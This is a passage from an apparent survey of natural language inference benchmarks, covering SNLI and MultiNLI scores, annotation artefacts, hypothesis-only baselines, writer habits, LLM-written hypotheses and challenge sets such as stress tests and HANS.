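After that, most of the improvement came from pre-training. Individual annotators matched SNLI's gold label 89.0% of the time. In the results table that accompanies the Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, the first single model to exceed that rate is a pre-trained language model from 2018, with 89.9%. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reported 92.9% on SNLI for RoBERTa, a fine-tuned encoder of the same family as BERT, after training it on SNLI, MultiNLI, pairs from a fact-checking dataset and the first two rounds of the paper's own data. RoBERTa scored 92.6% when trained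 on only SNLI and MultiNLI, so the other data made little difference to its SNLI score.

| System | Year | How it handles the pair | SNLI test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier without word features (Bowman and colleagues) | 2015 | overlap and length only | 50.4% |
| LSTM (Bowman and colleagues) | 2015 | one summary per sentence | 77.6% |
| Classifier with word features (Bowman and colleagues) | 2015 | words and word combinations | 78.2% |
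| Word-by-word attention (Rocktäschel and colleagues) | 2015 | looks back at premise words | 83.5% |
| Match-LSTM (Wang and Jiang) | 2015 | accumulates word comparisons | 86.1% |
| Decomposable attention (Parikh and colleagues) | 2016 | word comparisons, little word order | 86.8% |
| ESIM with parse trees (Chen and colleagues) | 2016 | attention between recurrent layers | 88.6% |
| RoBERTa (Nie and colleagues) | 2019 | pre-trained, then fine-tuned | 92.9% |

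The error rate on SNLI fell by about two thirds, from 21.8% for the best system in the 2015 paper that introduced the dataset to 7.1% for RoBERTa. Many of the gains in between are less certain. With 9,824 test pairs and accuracy around 88%, sampling error could plausibly explain a difference of less than about 0.9 points between two published scores. The gain from parse trees was 0.6 points, or 59 pairs, which is within that range.

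### How researchers read the scores

Most authors took the rise as progress in language understanding. Rocktäschel and colleagues described their network as reasoning over the entailments of pairs of words and phrases, and gave examples where its attention linked "camel" to "animal" and "pink" to "blue". They cautioned that the network did not have to rely on the attended words alone. Chen and colleagues presented their work as a step forward on a problem basic to "true natural language understanding", and took their result with parse trees as evidence that syntax helps.

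Parikh and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion from their own record score, that comparing pairs of words mattered more than representing whole sentences, "at least for this task". This finding is as much about SNLI as about language, because a system that ignores word order can score 86% only if few of the test pairs depend on it. Systems did badly on the pairs that did. Both versions of Parikh and colleagues' model, and the two rival systems they compared it with, wrongly labelled "A band watches the fans play" as entailed by "A band playing with fans watching". Every system that Bowman and colleagues tried had also failed on the pair "A woman prepares ingredients for a bowl of soup" and "A soup bowl prepares a woman".

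There was some evidence that the networks had learned something more general. When Bowman and colleagues trained their LSTM on SNLI and then on SICK, it scored 80.8% on SICK, over nine points more than when trained on SICK alone. The same approach failed on RTE-3, where 800 training pairs were too few for the network to adapt to news text. In 2017 Alexis Conneau and colleagues found that sentence representations learned from NLI data worked better on a range of other tasks than any earlier representations. These gains are reasonable evidence that SNLI was good training material, but weaker evidence that a system with a high SNLI score could do inference.

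*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) argued that SNLI had become too easy, mainly because its premises were image captions. A caption describes a visible scene in a short, simple sentence and rarely mentions beliefs, obligations or past events. The paper also reported that the best systems were within a few points of human accuracy on SNLI, which left little room to compare strong models. The new corpus used different premises but kept SNLI's method of writing hypotheses.

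### MultiNLI: ten genres, five of them unseen

Williams and colleagues built MultiNLI, which has about 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres. Five genres appear in the training data: fiction, government documents, *Slate* articles, telephone conversations and travel guides. The other five appear only in the development and test sets: face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, the 9/11 Commission's report, non-fiction from Oxford University Press and short pieces on linguistics from *Verbatim*. Each genre has 2,000 test pairs. Researchers report a "matched" score for the five training genres and a "mismatched" score for the other five to see whether a system's abilities carry over to unfamiliar kinds of text.

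MultiNLI's source sentences were not photo captions like SNLI's, so the sentences in a pair no longer shared a single pictured scene, and the team expected annotators to disagree more. They wrote five versions of the instructions for different kinds of text, asking for sentences about "the situation or event in the line", and revised them after trial runs. To their surprise, agreement was almost the same as for SNLI. All five annotators agreed on 58.2% of the relabelled pairs, 1.8% of the pairs had no gold label, and individual annotators matched the gold label 88.7% of the time.

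The language in MultiNLI was much more varied than in SNLI. Verbs of belief such as "think" and "know" occurred in 19% of development pairs, compared with under 1% in SNLI. Modal verbs such as "should" rose from under 1% to 28%, and conditionals from 4% to 15%. One pair has the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The gold label is neutral, because people can avoid meat and eat dairy for other reasons.

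MultiNLI was harder for models than SNLI. When Williams and colleagues tested ESIM, it scored 86.7% on SNLI but 72.3% on MultiNLI's matched genres when trained on MultiNLI. Adding SNLI to the training data barely changed the MultiNLI score. Because annotators agreed as much on MultiNLI as on SNLI, Williams and colleagues concluded that there was plenty of room for improvement.

ESIM did almost as well on the unseen genres as on the familiar ones, scoring 72.1%, 0.2 points lower. Results were also fairly consistent across the matched and mismatched test sets in a competition that year, described in *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017). All five teams beat the simpler baselines, and the best single model reached 74.5% on the matched set. No gap opened later either, although Williams and colleagues had expected one as models learned to fit the training genres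 more closely. When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI and MultiNLI, it scored 90.8% on the matched development set and 90.6% on the mismatched one.

One likely reason is that only the premise in each pair came from the new genre. The same pool of workers wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres, following similar instructions, so the hypotheses for an unseen genre were similar in style to those in the training data.

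*XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018) extended the test to other languages. The team collected 7,500 new English pairs by the MultiNLI method and hired translators to produce versions in 14 more languages, from French to Swahili and Urdu, for a total of 112,500 pairs. The translations kept the labels of the English originals, which was mostly safe. When bilingual annotators labeled one sample in English and another in French, they matched the original label for 85% of the English pairs and 83% of the French pairs. However, the team found a Chinese pair in which "upright" had become "sitting upright", which contradicted a premise about standing.

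### Why the protocol favours formulaic writing

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) uses the term "elicited" for datasets such as SNLI and MultiNLI, in which people are asked to write the hypotheses. Elicitation is fast. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) reports that professional annotators working on the MultiNLI task took three to four minutes for a premise and its three hypotheses, or 45 to 60 pairs an hour. The expert who wrote pairs for RTE-5 managed about six an hour, and only about three of those passed the organisers' checks. One person could write a training set as large as SNLI's in roughly five or six years at the faster rate, compared with 83 years at the slower one.

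The work is fast because writers have to do little beyond satisfying the label. Mechanical Turk workers earn a fixed amount per task, so those who finish sooner earn more per hour. The relabelling step checks only whether other people agree with the label, so a dull sentence passes as easily as an inventive one, or more easily if its label is more obvious. Nobody compares the hypotheses that a single worker writes, so a worker who finds a recipe that always produces a valid contradiction has an incentive to keep using it. MultiNLI's 387 workers wrote over 1,100 pairs each on average.

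Writers can easily find formulas for all three kinds of sentence. For an entailment, they can drop a detail or use a more general word. For a neutral sentence, they need only add a detail that the premise doesn't settle, such as a reason. For a contradiction, they can put the same people somewhere else, doing something incompatible. The examples in SNLI's instructions follow these formulas, with animals outdoors for the entailment, puppies after a stick for the neutral sentence and pets on a couch for the contradiction.

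Bowman tagged 100 SNLI test pairs by hand in 2016 and found such habits in the hypotheses. Nine mostly repeated the premise and added a phrase, an adjective or an adverb, and eight of those were neutral. The three of the form "There is X" were all entailments, and the two unrelated to the premise were both contradictions. The sample is too small for reliable percentages, but it shows how a sentence's form can depend on its label. Only one contradiction simply added a negation, so letting annotators write freely had at least avoided the most obvious pattern in SICK.

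SNLI's organisers knew that workers might repeat themselves, and their FAQ warned against using one sentence for many captions, which a few workers had done. Closer supervision helps but takes effort. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues gave their 19 professional annotators regular feedback to discourage patterns such as always writing shorter entailments than contradictions. They also tried giving annotators a copy of the premise to edit instead of an empty box. This largely removed the link between negation and contradiction and took about as long as writing from scratch. But models trained on the edited pairs did no better on other language tasks than models trained on ordinary ones, so there was little reason to switch for anyone who wanted NLI data mainly as training material.

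Even a conscientious writer tends to fill gaps with whatever comes to mind first. Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, argued that SNLI's protocol was therefore prone to amplifying stereotypes. They looked for words that occurred together more often than chance would predict, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(w₁, w₂) = log [p(w₁, w₂) / (p(w₁) p(w₂))].

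*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) applies the same measure to SNLI and to versions of it written by language models. In both, the words most associated with men concern violence, work and physical activity. Those in SNLI include "wrestling", "suits" and "poker". So hurried workers can't be the whole explanation, although the language models had learned from human writing. Sheng Zhang and colleagues raised a broader objection in 2017, warning that people's responses to such prompts were "unlikely to contain a wide range of possible common-sense inferences".

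These habits affect a benchmark's scores only if systems can exploit them, and the simple classifier from 2015 already had features that made this possible. One of its six feature types recorded the words and two-word sequences in the hypothesis and ignored the premise. Bowman and colleagues reported the classifier's results without any word features, but not its results with the hypothesis features alone.

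## 2018 to 2019: models that answer without reading the premise

In the spring of 2018, three groups independently trained classifiers on SNLI's hypotheses alone. In principle, such a hypothesis-only model should not beat the majority-class baseline, because the label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, gives the example hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool", which is an entailment if the premise describes two boys swimming in the pool, neutral if it describes two girls playing basketball, and a contradiction if it describes two women swimming.

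The baseline on SNLI's test set is 34.3%, and all three classifiers roughly doubled it. Tsuchiya's scored 63.3% using only single words. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reached 67.0% with fastText, an off-the-shelf program that counts words and pairs of adjacent words. Adam Poliak and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0% with a neural network that processed the hypothesis in order. The network gained less than six points over single words, so most of the usable information was in the choice of words. The best system in the 2015 paper that introduced SNLI had scored 78.2% using both the premise and the hypothesis.

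### Ten datasets without their premises

Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on nine other datasets. Outside SNLI and MultiNLI, the hypotheses came from rules, templates, programs or existing text. The MultiNLI figures are for the development sets.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Majority class | Hypothesis-only | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | people, writing for a given label | 34.3% | 69.0% | 34.7 |
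| MultiNLI, matched | people, writing for a given label | 35.4% | 55.5% | 20.1 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | people, writing for a given label | 35.2% | 55.2% | 20.0 |
| SPR | templates about participants in an event | 65.4% | 86.6% | 21.1 |
| SciTail | answers to science questions, as statements | 60.0% | 66.6% | 6.5 |
| JOCI | programs that generate likely consequences | 57.3% | 62.6% | 5.3 |
| FN+ | premise with a word replaced | 57.5% | 61.1% | 3.6 |
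| ADD-1 | premise with an adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0 |
| SICK | captions edited by rule | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0 |
| MPE | simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0 |
| DPR | premise with its pronoun replaced by a noun | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

The hypothesis-only model beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets, with the largest margin on SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues got similar results on MultiNLI using fastText, which reached 53.9% accuracy on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set. MultiNLI's variety of genres seems to have weakened the cues without removing them.

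The hypothesis-only model succeeded on SPR for a different reason. SPR's hypotheses are statements such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can label correctly without a premise. The model even beat the best published SPR system, which had scored 80.6%. It had learned something true about experts and campaigns, so its success is hardly an annotation artefact, but the dataset still cannot show whether a system uses the premise.

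FN+'s builders made false pairs by swapping in a wrong word, which could produce nonsense like "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 hypotheses by hand and found that 78 of the 100 labeled "entailed" were grammatical, compared with 29 of the other 100. A model could therefore improve its score by detecting bad grammar.

### Telltale words and lengths

In SNLI and MultiNLI, the cues match the shortcuts you would expect hurried writers to take. Contradictions often contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". In an example from a conference poster by Gururangan and colleagues, the premise describes an older man in a red cap, and a worker wrote "Nobody wears a cap." Other contradictions mention sleep, which rules out nearly every activity in a photo. Cats are also a sign of contradiction, probably because Flickr has so many pictures of dogs; one worker, for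 example, changed three racing dogs to three racing cats.

Entailed hypotheses often replace specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" and "beach" with "outdoors". They also tend to leave out people's sex and replace exact numbers with "some" or "at least". Neutral hypotheses often add an adjective such as "tall" or "sad", a superlative such as "favorite", or a reason beginning with "because". The example in SNLI's instructions, which uses "animals" and "outdoors", may have prompted some of these patterns.

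The length of a hypothesis is also a cue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed.

### From single words to 67%

Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word w points to a label l by the share of its uses that carry that label:

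p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w).

SNLI's labels are balanced, so a word unrelated to the label would have about one third of its uses under each. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, by Grace Proebsting and Adam Poliak, reports word counts for a part of SNLI with 133,629 training pairs. "Nobody" occurs 592 times, 93% of them in contradictions, and "sleeping" occurs 1,747 times, 84% of them in contradictions. Some phrases are even more reliable clues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" is a contradiction.

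But these two words cannot explain much of the score. A program that answered "contradiction" whenever it found "Nobody" or "sleeping", and guessed at random otherwise, would get about 1,240 more of the 133,629 pairs right than one that always guessed, a gain of less than one percentage point. Each of the five words that Gururangan and colleagues list as most typical of contradiction occurs in at most 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions. A hypothesis-only model needs many cues, most of them weaker than these.

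Tsuchiya's Naive Bayes classifier combines cues in the simplest way. For a hypothesis with words x₁ to xₙ, it chooses the label y with the highest value of

P(y) ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | y).

P(y) is how common the label is, and P(xᵢ | y) is how common the word is among hypotheses with that label. Suppose a hypothesis contains three words that each appear in half of neutral hypotheses and in a quarter of the hypotheses with each of the other two labels. With balanced labels, the products for neutral and the other two labels are in the ratio 0.5³ to 0.25³ to 0.25³, or 8 to 1 to 1. Together the three words give 80% confidence in neutral, while each alone would give only 50%. The calculation treats the words as independent, which they rarely are, but it shows how a program can use patterns too faint for a person to notice in any one example.

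To rank the cues, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, which Rudinger and colleagues had applied to pairs of words. For a word and a label it comes to

PMI(w, l) = log [p(l | w) / p(l)].

With natural logarithms, this gives log(0.93/0.333) = 1.03 for "Nobody" and contradiction, and 0.92 for "sleeping". But any word that occurs only once in the dataset gets log 3 = 1.10 for whichever label it has, and would outrank both. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before calculating. In Proebsting and Poliak's sample, this would lower the score of a word that occurs once to 0.01, "Nobody" to 0.78 and "sleeping" to 0.83. "Sleeping" now ranks above "Nobody" because it is about three times as common, even though it is slightly less reliable.

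### Easy items and hard items

If two thirds of SNLI can be labelled from the hypothesis alone, a high score no longer shows that a system compares the two sentences. Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an easy part, which their fastText model had labelled correctly, and a hard part, which it had labelled incorrectly. The hard part of SNLI is now known as SNLI-Hard. They retrained three strong systems on the full training data and scored them on each part. Tsuchiya did the same with two LSTM networks, using his own classifier to make the split.

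| System, with both sentences | Dataset | Full test | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, separate summaries (Tsuchiya) | SNLI | 76.8% | 87.8% | 57.8% |
| LSTM, premise then hypothesis (Tsuchiya) | SNLI | 81.4% | 90.1% | 65.6% |
| Decomposable attention (Gururangan and colleagues) | SNLI | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM (Gururangan and colleagues) | SNLI | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN (Gururangan and colleagues) | SNLI | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |
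| Decomposable attention (Gururangan and colleagues) | MultiNLI, matched | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM (Gururangan and colleagues) | MultiNLI, matched | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN (Gururangan and colleagues) | MultiNLI, matched | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

DIIN, a network that compares every word of one sentence with every word of the other, scored 20.7 points lower on the hard part of SNLI than on the easy part. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that researchers had overestimated their models and that NLI remained an open problem. The artefacts had inflated the scores of every system in this small group, but the systems ranked in the same order on the hard items, with wider gaps between them. DIIN led decomposable attention by 1.8 points on the whole SNLI test and by 3.3 on its hard part.

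Part of the drop would probably occur even in a system that used no shortcuts, because pairs that are mislabeled or difficult for other reasons are more likely to end up in the hard part. Neither paper reports how well people do on the hard pairs, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from shortcuts.

The hard part also contains cues, because it keeps only the items where the cues pointed to the wrong label. Removing all contradictions that contain "no", for example, leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a cue for those labels. Gururangan and colleagues give this as a reason not to clean a training set by deleting its easy items. They also point out that many easy items test real knowledge, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. Each of these items is correct on its own, but certain words occur too often with certain labels. They suggest balancing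 the cues across labels, or warning writers during collection when they overuse a formula.

### Habits of individual writers

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, asked whether a fine-tuned BERT model learns the habits of particular writers in addition to the task. Some of MultiNLI's writers produced far more hypotheses than others, and the most productive one wrote almost a tenth of the pairs they examined. They also tested OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, two question-answering datasets in which crowdworkers wrote the questions.

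In the first experiment, they put an identifier for the writer in front of each example. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI and from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA. A smaller rise on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant. Knowing who wrote an example should not help a model answer it, so some writers must have had habits that were related to the answers. The team then trained BERT to identify the writer from the text alone. Its F-measures were 0.76 to 0.91 for the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers, but below 0.5 for the most productive MultiNLI writers.

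Finally, the team tested models on examples by writers who were absent from the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was up to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. On MultiNLI, the difference ranged from 4.6 points lower to 2.5 points higher, depending on the group of new writers. Some people write harder examples, which could also explain lower accuracy. To test this, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a writer's examples into the training set, which should make little difference if the examples were hard in themselves. Accuracy rose quickly on both question-answering datasets, by 10 to 20 points, but barely changed on MultiNLI.

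There is only weak evidence that individual writers affected results on MultiNLI, and the differences between writers seem mostly to reflect the difficulty of their examples. Geva and colleagues suggest that the dataset's size and the more even division of work among its writers protected it from such effects. The habits that mattered in MultiNLI were mainly ones its writers shared, so using different writers for the training and test sets, as the paper recommends, would not remove them.

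### Whether full models ignore the premise

A hypothesis-only model can use only the cues. A model that sees both sentences could use the same cues or reach the same answers by comparing the sentences. The 2018 experiments showed that relying on the cues was possible, and researchers then had to find out how often models given both sentences did so.

Tsuchiya had already tested networks trained on both sentences by replacing every word of the premise with a symbol for an unknown word. They still got 66.0% and 56.7% of his easy items right, and about 34% of the hard ones. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) found the same pattern in a RoBERTa model given uninformative premises, which scored 51.4% on easy items and 28.1% on hard ones. These results are evidence that the models had learned the cues, but weaker evidence of how they answer when the premise is intact, because even a model that relies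 on the premise has to give some answer without it.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) kept the premises meaningful. They chose SNLI pairs that a simple model or a hypothesis-only model had labelled correctly, and rewrote only the premise so that the right label changed. In one pair, a girl walks an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The new premise puts her on the ox in the Sahara, which turns the contradiction into an entailment. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would give the same answer as before and be wrong.

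The full RoBERTa model got about 73% of the 300 edited pairs right, compared with its usual 91% on SNLI. Its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment. A program that counted words in both sentences got 16%. RoBERTa clearly used the premise, often when cues in the hypothesis favoured a different label. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high hypothesis-only score is a sign that a full model might be ignoring the premise, but doesn't prove that it is.

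Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, got a less reassuring result on MultiNLI with a test that doesn't require rewriting any sentences. They took pairs that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from another random pair. The new premise is nearly always unrelated to the hypothesis, so the right answer becomes neutral. They left out SNLI because two random captions often seem to describe the same man or dog. Fine-tuned models changed their answer for only 47% to 82% of the MultiNLI pairs, compared with at least 97% of the RTE pairs.

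These two results are compatible. A model may use the premise when it bears on the hypothesis and rely on the wording of the hypothesis when it doesn't. The datasets also differ. Across the datasets Elazar and colleagues tried, models usually reacted to the premise when the hypothesis-only score was low, but a high score was a poor predictor of whether they would. In three reading-comprehension datasets, models given only part of the input did far better than the baseline, yet models given the full input changed their answers over 95% of the time.

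Elazar and colleagues then added pairs with random premises, labelled neutral, to the MultiNLI training data. The share of answers that one model, T5-large, changed when given a random premise rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs stayed at 89.3%. So two models can have the same benchmark score even though one often keeps its answer when the premise is replaced with an irrelevant one and the other almost never does. However, a model that only checks whether the premise and hypothesis share words would also pass this test.

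### Cues that span both sentences

A hypothesis-only score near the baseline is even harder to interpret than a high one. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset to show why. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that the combination gave away the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
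|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so a model that sees only one sentence can't use it to predict the label. A model that sees both sentences can label every pair correctly from the code words, without understanding either sentence.

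SNLI has milder cues of this kind. Feng and colleagues' hypothesis-only BERT model scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised its score to 74.6%, which removed about 15% of its errors. Given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the single word "camera", it correctly answered contradiction. Children in captions that mention a camera are usually smiling at it. This is arguably knowledge about photographs, not the inference the item was meant to test. Gururangan and colleagues found another cue in word overlap, since 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

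The hypothesis-only check gave misleadingly good results for SICK and DPR. On SICK, Tsuchiya's classifier scored exactly at the baseline because it answered neutral for 4,919 of the 4,927 test pairs. Yet Alice Lai and Julia Hockenmaier had shown in 2014 that negation and word overlap predict SICK's labels well. DPR's hypotheses repeat the whole premise with the pronoun filled in, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient", so a model that sees only the hypothesis still has all the information in the premise. The hypothesis-only model scored 50% because it lacked the necessary knowledge, and so did the best full system of the time.

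The check has since become common practice, and Nie and colleagues applied it to Adversarial NLI, but the results depend on how researchers run it. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, prompted two large language models with the hypotheses alone. Their F-measures were 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and the paper takes this as a sign that the dataset is robust against simple artefacts. But the classifiers of 2018 found their cues by training on thousands of labelled hypotheses, and a model without that training cannot learn which words go with which label in a new dataset.

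### Hypotheses written by language models

Language models can now write hypotheses far more cheaply than people. To test whether model-written hypotheses avoid the artefacts, Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B SNLI's original instructions, with small changes to the output format. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions and for the captions of an evaluation set. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each model by hand. They agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 92.7% for SNLI's own. They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

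A BERT classifier fine-tuned separately on each dataset, using only the hypotheses, scored 72% on the human-written ones. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports scores of 86% on hypotheses written by Mistral, 91% on Llama 2's and 96% on GPT-4's. GPT-4's pairs had the most accurate labels but also the strongest artefacts, so checking the labels would not have revealed the problem.

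The models used many of the same formulas as people, but far more often. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of all those it produced. Mistral used "there" 16,707 times, 99% of them in entailments, and probably copied it from "There are animals outdoors", the example in the instructions. Naive Bayes classifiers given only the ten most informative words scored above 60% on each model's data but barely beat the baseline on SNLI. A classifier trained on the human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's and 72% on SNLI itself, so GPT-4 seems to have repeated the crowdworkers' habits more consistently than they did.

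The comparison put the models at somewhat of a disadvantage. Thousands of people wrote SNLI, while a single model wrote each of the new datasets. The models also received one caption at a time, so they could not follow the advice in SNLI's FAQ against reusing a sentence. Proebsting and Poliak tried only one prompt, and all their models date from 2023. Their results show what happens when a dataset builder uses model output unfiltered, and a better procedure might well avoid some of the problems they found.

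### An artefact in the evidence

The same kind of problem appears in fact verification, where a system decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is not enough to tell. These labels closely match entailment, contradiction and neutral, with the evidence as the premise. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, studied how dataset builders produce items with the third label. One easy way is to use a fixed placeholder instead of evidence, while a harder way is to use a passage on the claim's subject that doesn't settle the claim.

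Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three encoders, five times each, on scientific claims with placeholders. All 15 models reached an F-measure of 1.000 for "not enough information" when the test also used placeholders, and all scored 0.000 when it used related but insufficient passages. The models had learned to spot the placeholder, and they never gave the label without it. One model missed all 54 test items that human judges had confirmed as insufficient. Smaller experiments on two other fact-checking datasets, FEVER and HoVer, showed the same pattern.

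The placeholder is a deliberately extreme case, but it shows that the 2018 check, which gives a model only the claim, cannot detect cues in the evidence. Qiu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that had an F-measure of 0.793 on the related passages without fine-tuning. It scored 0.054 after fine-tuning on placeholder items, and 0.817 when fine-tuned instead on a mixture of five kinds of insufficient evidence.

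## 2018 to 2020: test sets built to expose one weakness at a time

A high hypothesis-only score shows that a dataset contains a shortcut, but it is weak evidence that a particular model uses it. Researchers began to test models for specific shortcuts with challenge sets, which are sentence pairs written so that a chosen shortcut gives the wrong label. One such shortcut is answering "entailment" whenever two sentences share most of their words. A model that does well on the ordinary test but badly on these pairs probably relies on the shortcut, provided that people find the pairs easy and the pairs are not unusual in other ways.

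A model that follows the shortcut would score close to 0%, well below chance, on pairs written so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

FraCaS, built by semanticists, had isolated single phenomena in a similar way, and GLUE included a small diagnostic set of this kind. The challenge sets of 2018 and 2019 were much larger and targeted known tendencies of neural networks.

### One changed word

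In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (2018), Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase in the premise. "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar", a contradiction because SNLI treats both sentences as descriptions of the same photo. Replacing "sad" with "unhappy" gave an entailment. Every replacement word occurred in SNLI's training set, so no system trained on it could fail because a word was new.

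After crowdworkers checked the pairs, 8,193 remained. The team estimated human accuracy at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI by the same method. The systems scored much lower on the new pairs than on SNLI's.

| System, trained on SNLI | SNLI test | Changed-word test | Changed-word test, with MultiNLI added to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 84.7% | 51.9% | 65.8% |
| Stacked sentence encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% | 68.2% |
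| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% | 74.9% |
| KIM (ESIM with WordNet relations) | 88.6% | 83.5% | – |

KIM beats ESIM by less than one point on SNLI but by 18 points on the new pairs. The SNLI test set therefore barely showed a large difference in how well the two systems handle word meanings.

The total scores can mislead, because 7,164 of the pairs are contradictions. A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87%, more than any system in the table. Glockner and colleagues therefore advise against using the set for training or as a main benchmark. The breakdown by type of word is more informative. ESIM got 96% of the color pairs right, but only 25% of the country pairs and 3% of the planet pairs.

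ESIM's accuracy depended largely on how often the two words had been contrasted in its training data. It was 40% when the pair had never appeared in a training contradiction, 71% when it had appeared one to four times, and over 90% when it had appeared at least five times. Embeddings made the problem worse because they represent words like "Mexico" and "Peru" with similar numbers, so a network can easily treat them as near-synonyms. Decomposable attention, which leaves its embeddings fixed during training, got 46% of the contradictions right when the two words' embeddings were only moderately similar and 20% when they were almost identical.

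### Six stress tests

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) read 100 MultiNLI pairs that the best single model of the 2017 competition had got wrong, and sorted them by likely cause. Misleading word overlap accounted for 29%, negation for 13% and missing world knowledge for 12%. They then wrote programs to generate pairs for six of the causes and used the pairs to test six systems, all of which encode the premise and hypothesis separately.

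| Test | How the pairs differ from ordinary ones | Accuracy, lowest to highest of six systems |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiNLI, matched | – | 63.5% to 74.2% |
| Antonyms | "I love the Cinderella story" is paired with "I hate the Cinderella story" | 6.3% to 36.4% |
| Numbers | "350 pounds of cement" is paired with "less than 750 pounds" | 21.2% to 31.3% |
| Word overlap | hypothesis ends in "and true is true" | 47.2% to 58.3% |
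| Negation | hypothesis ends in "and false is not true" | 39.5% to 52.4% |
| Length | premise ends in "and true is true", five times over | 48.0% to 63.7% |
| Spelling | one word of the hypothesis has a typing error | 51.1% to 68.3% |

Three of the tests add a statement that is always true to a sentence. This doesn't change what the sentence entails or what entails it, so the old label still holds. The results are clearest for antonyms and numbers, where nearly every score is below the 33% expected from guessing. Every antonym pair is supposed to be a contradiction, but the two sentences share all their words except one. On average, 86% of the systems' errors on the matched antonym pairs were answers of "entailment".

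The negation test is harder to interpret. Naik and colleagues expected the word "not" to push systems towards "contradiction", but wrong answers of "neutral" increased instead. The phrase "and false is not true" also adds several words that the premise lacks, and this reduction in overlap probably did more harm than the negation. The word-overlap test also pushed systems towards "neutral". For five of the six systems, wrong answers of "neutral" rose from 33–39% of errors on ordinary MultiNLI to 74–86% on this test. The name of a challenge set is only its builders' guess about why models will fail, and they have to check that guess against the errors.

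### HANS: three rules that usually work

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a dataset that targets three heuristics based on sentence structure. A model that follows one of these heuristics answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis meets that heuristic's condition.

| Heuristic | Condition | The heuristic is right | The heuristic is wrong |
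|---|---|---|---|
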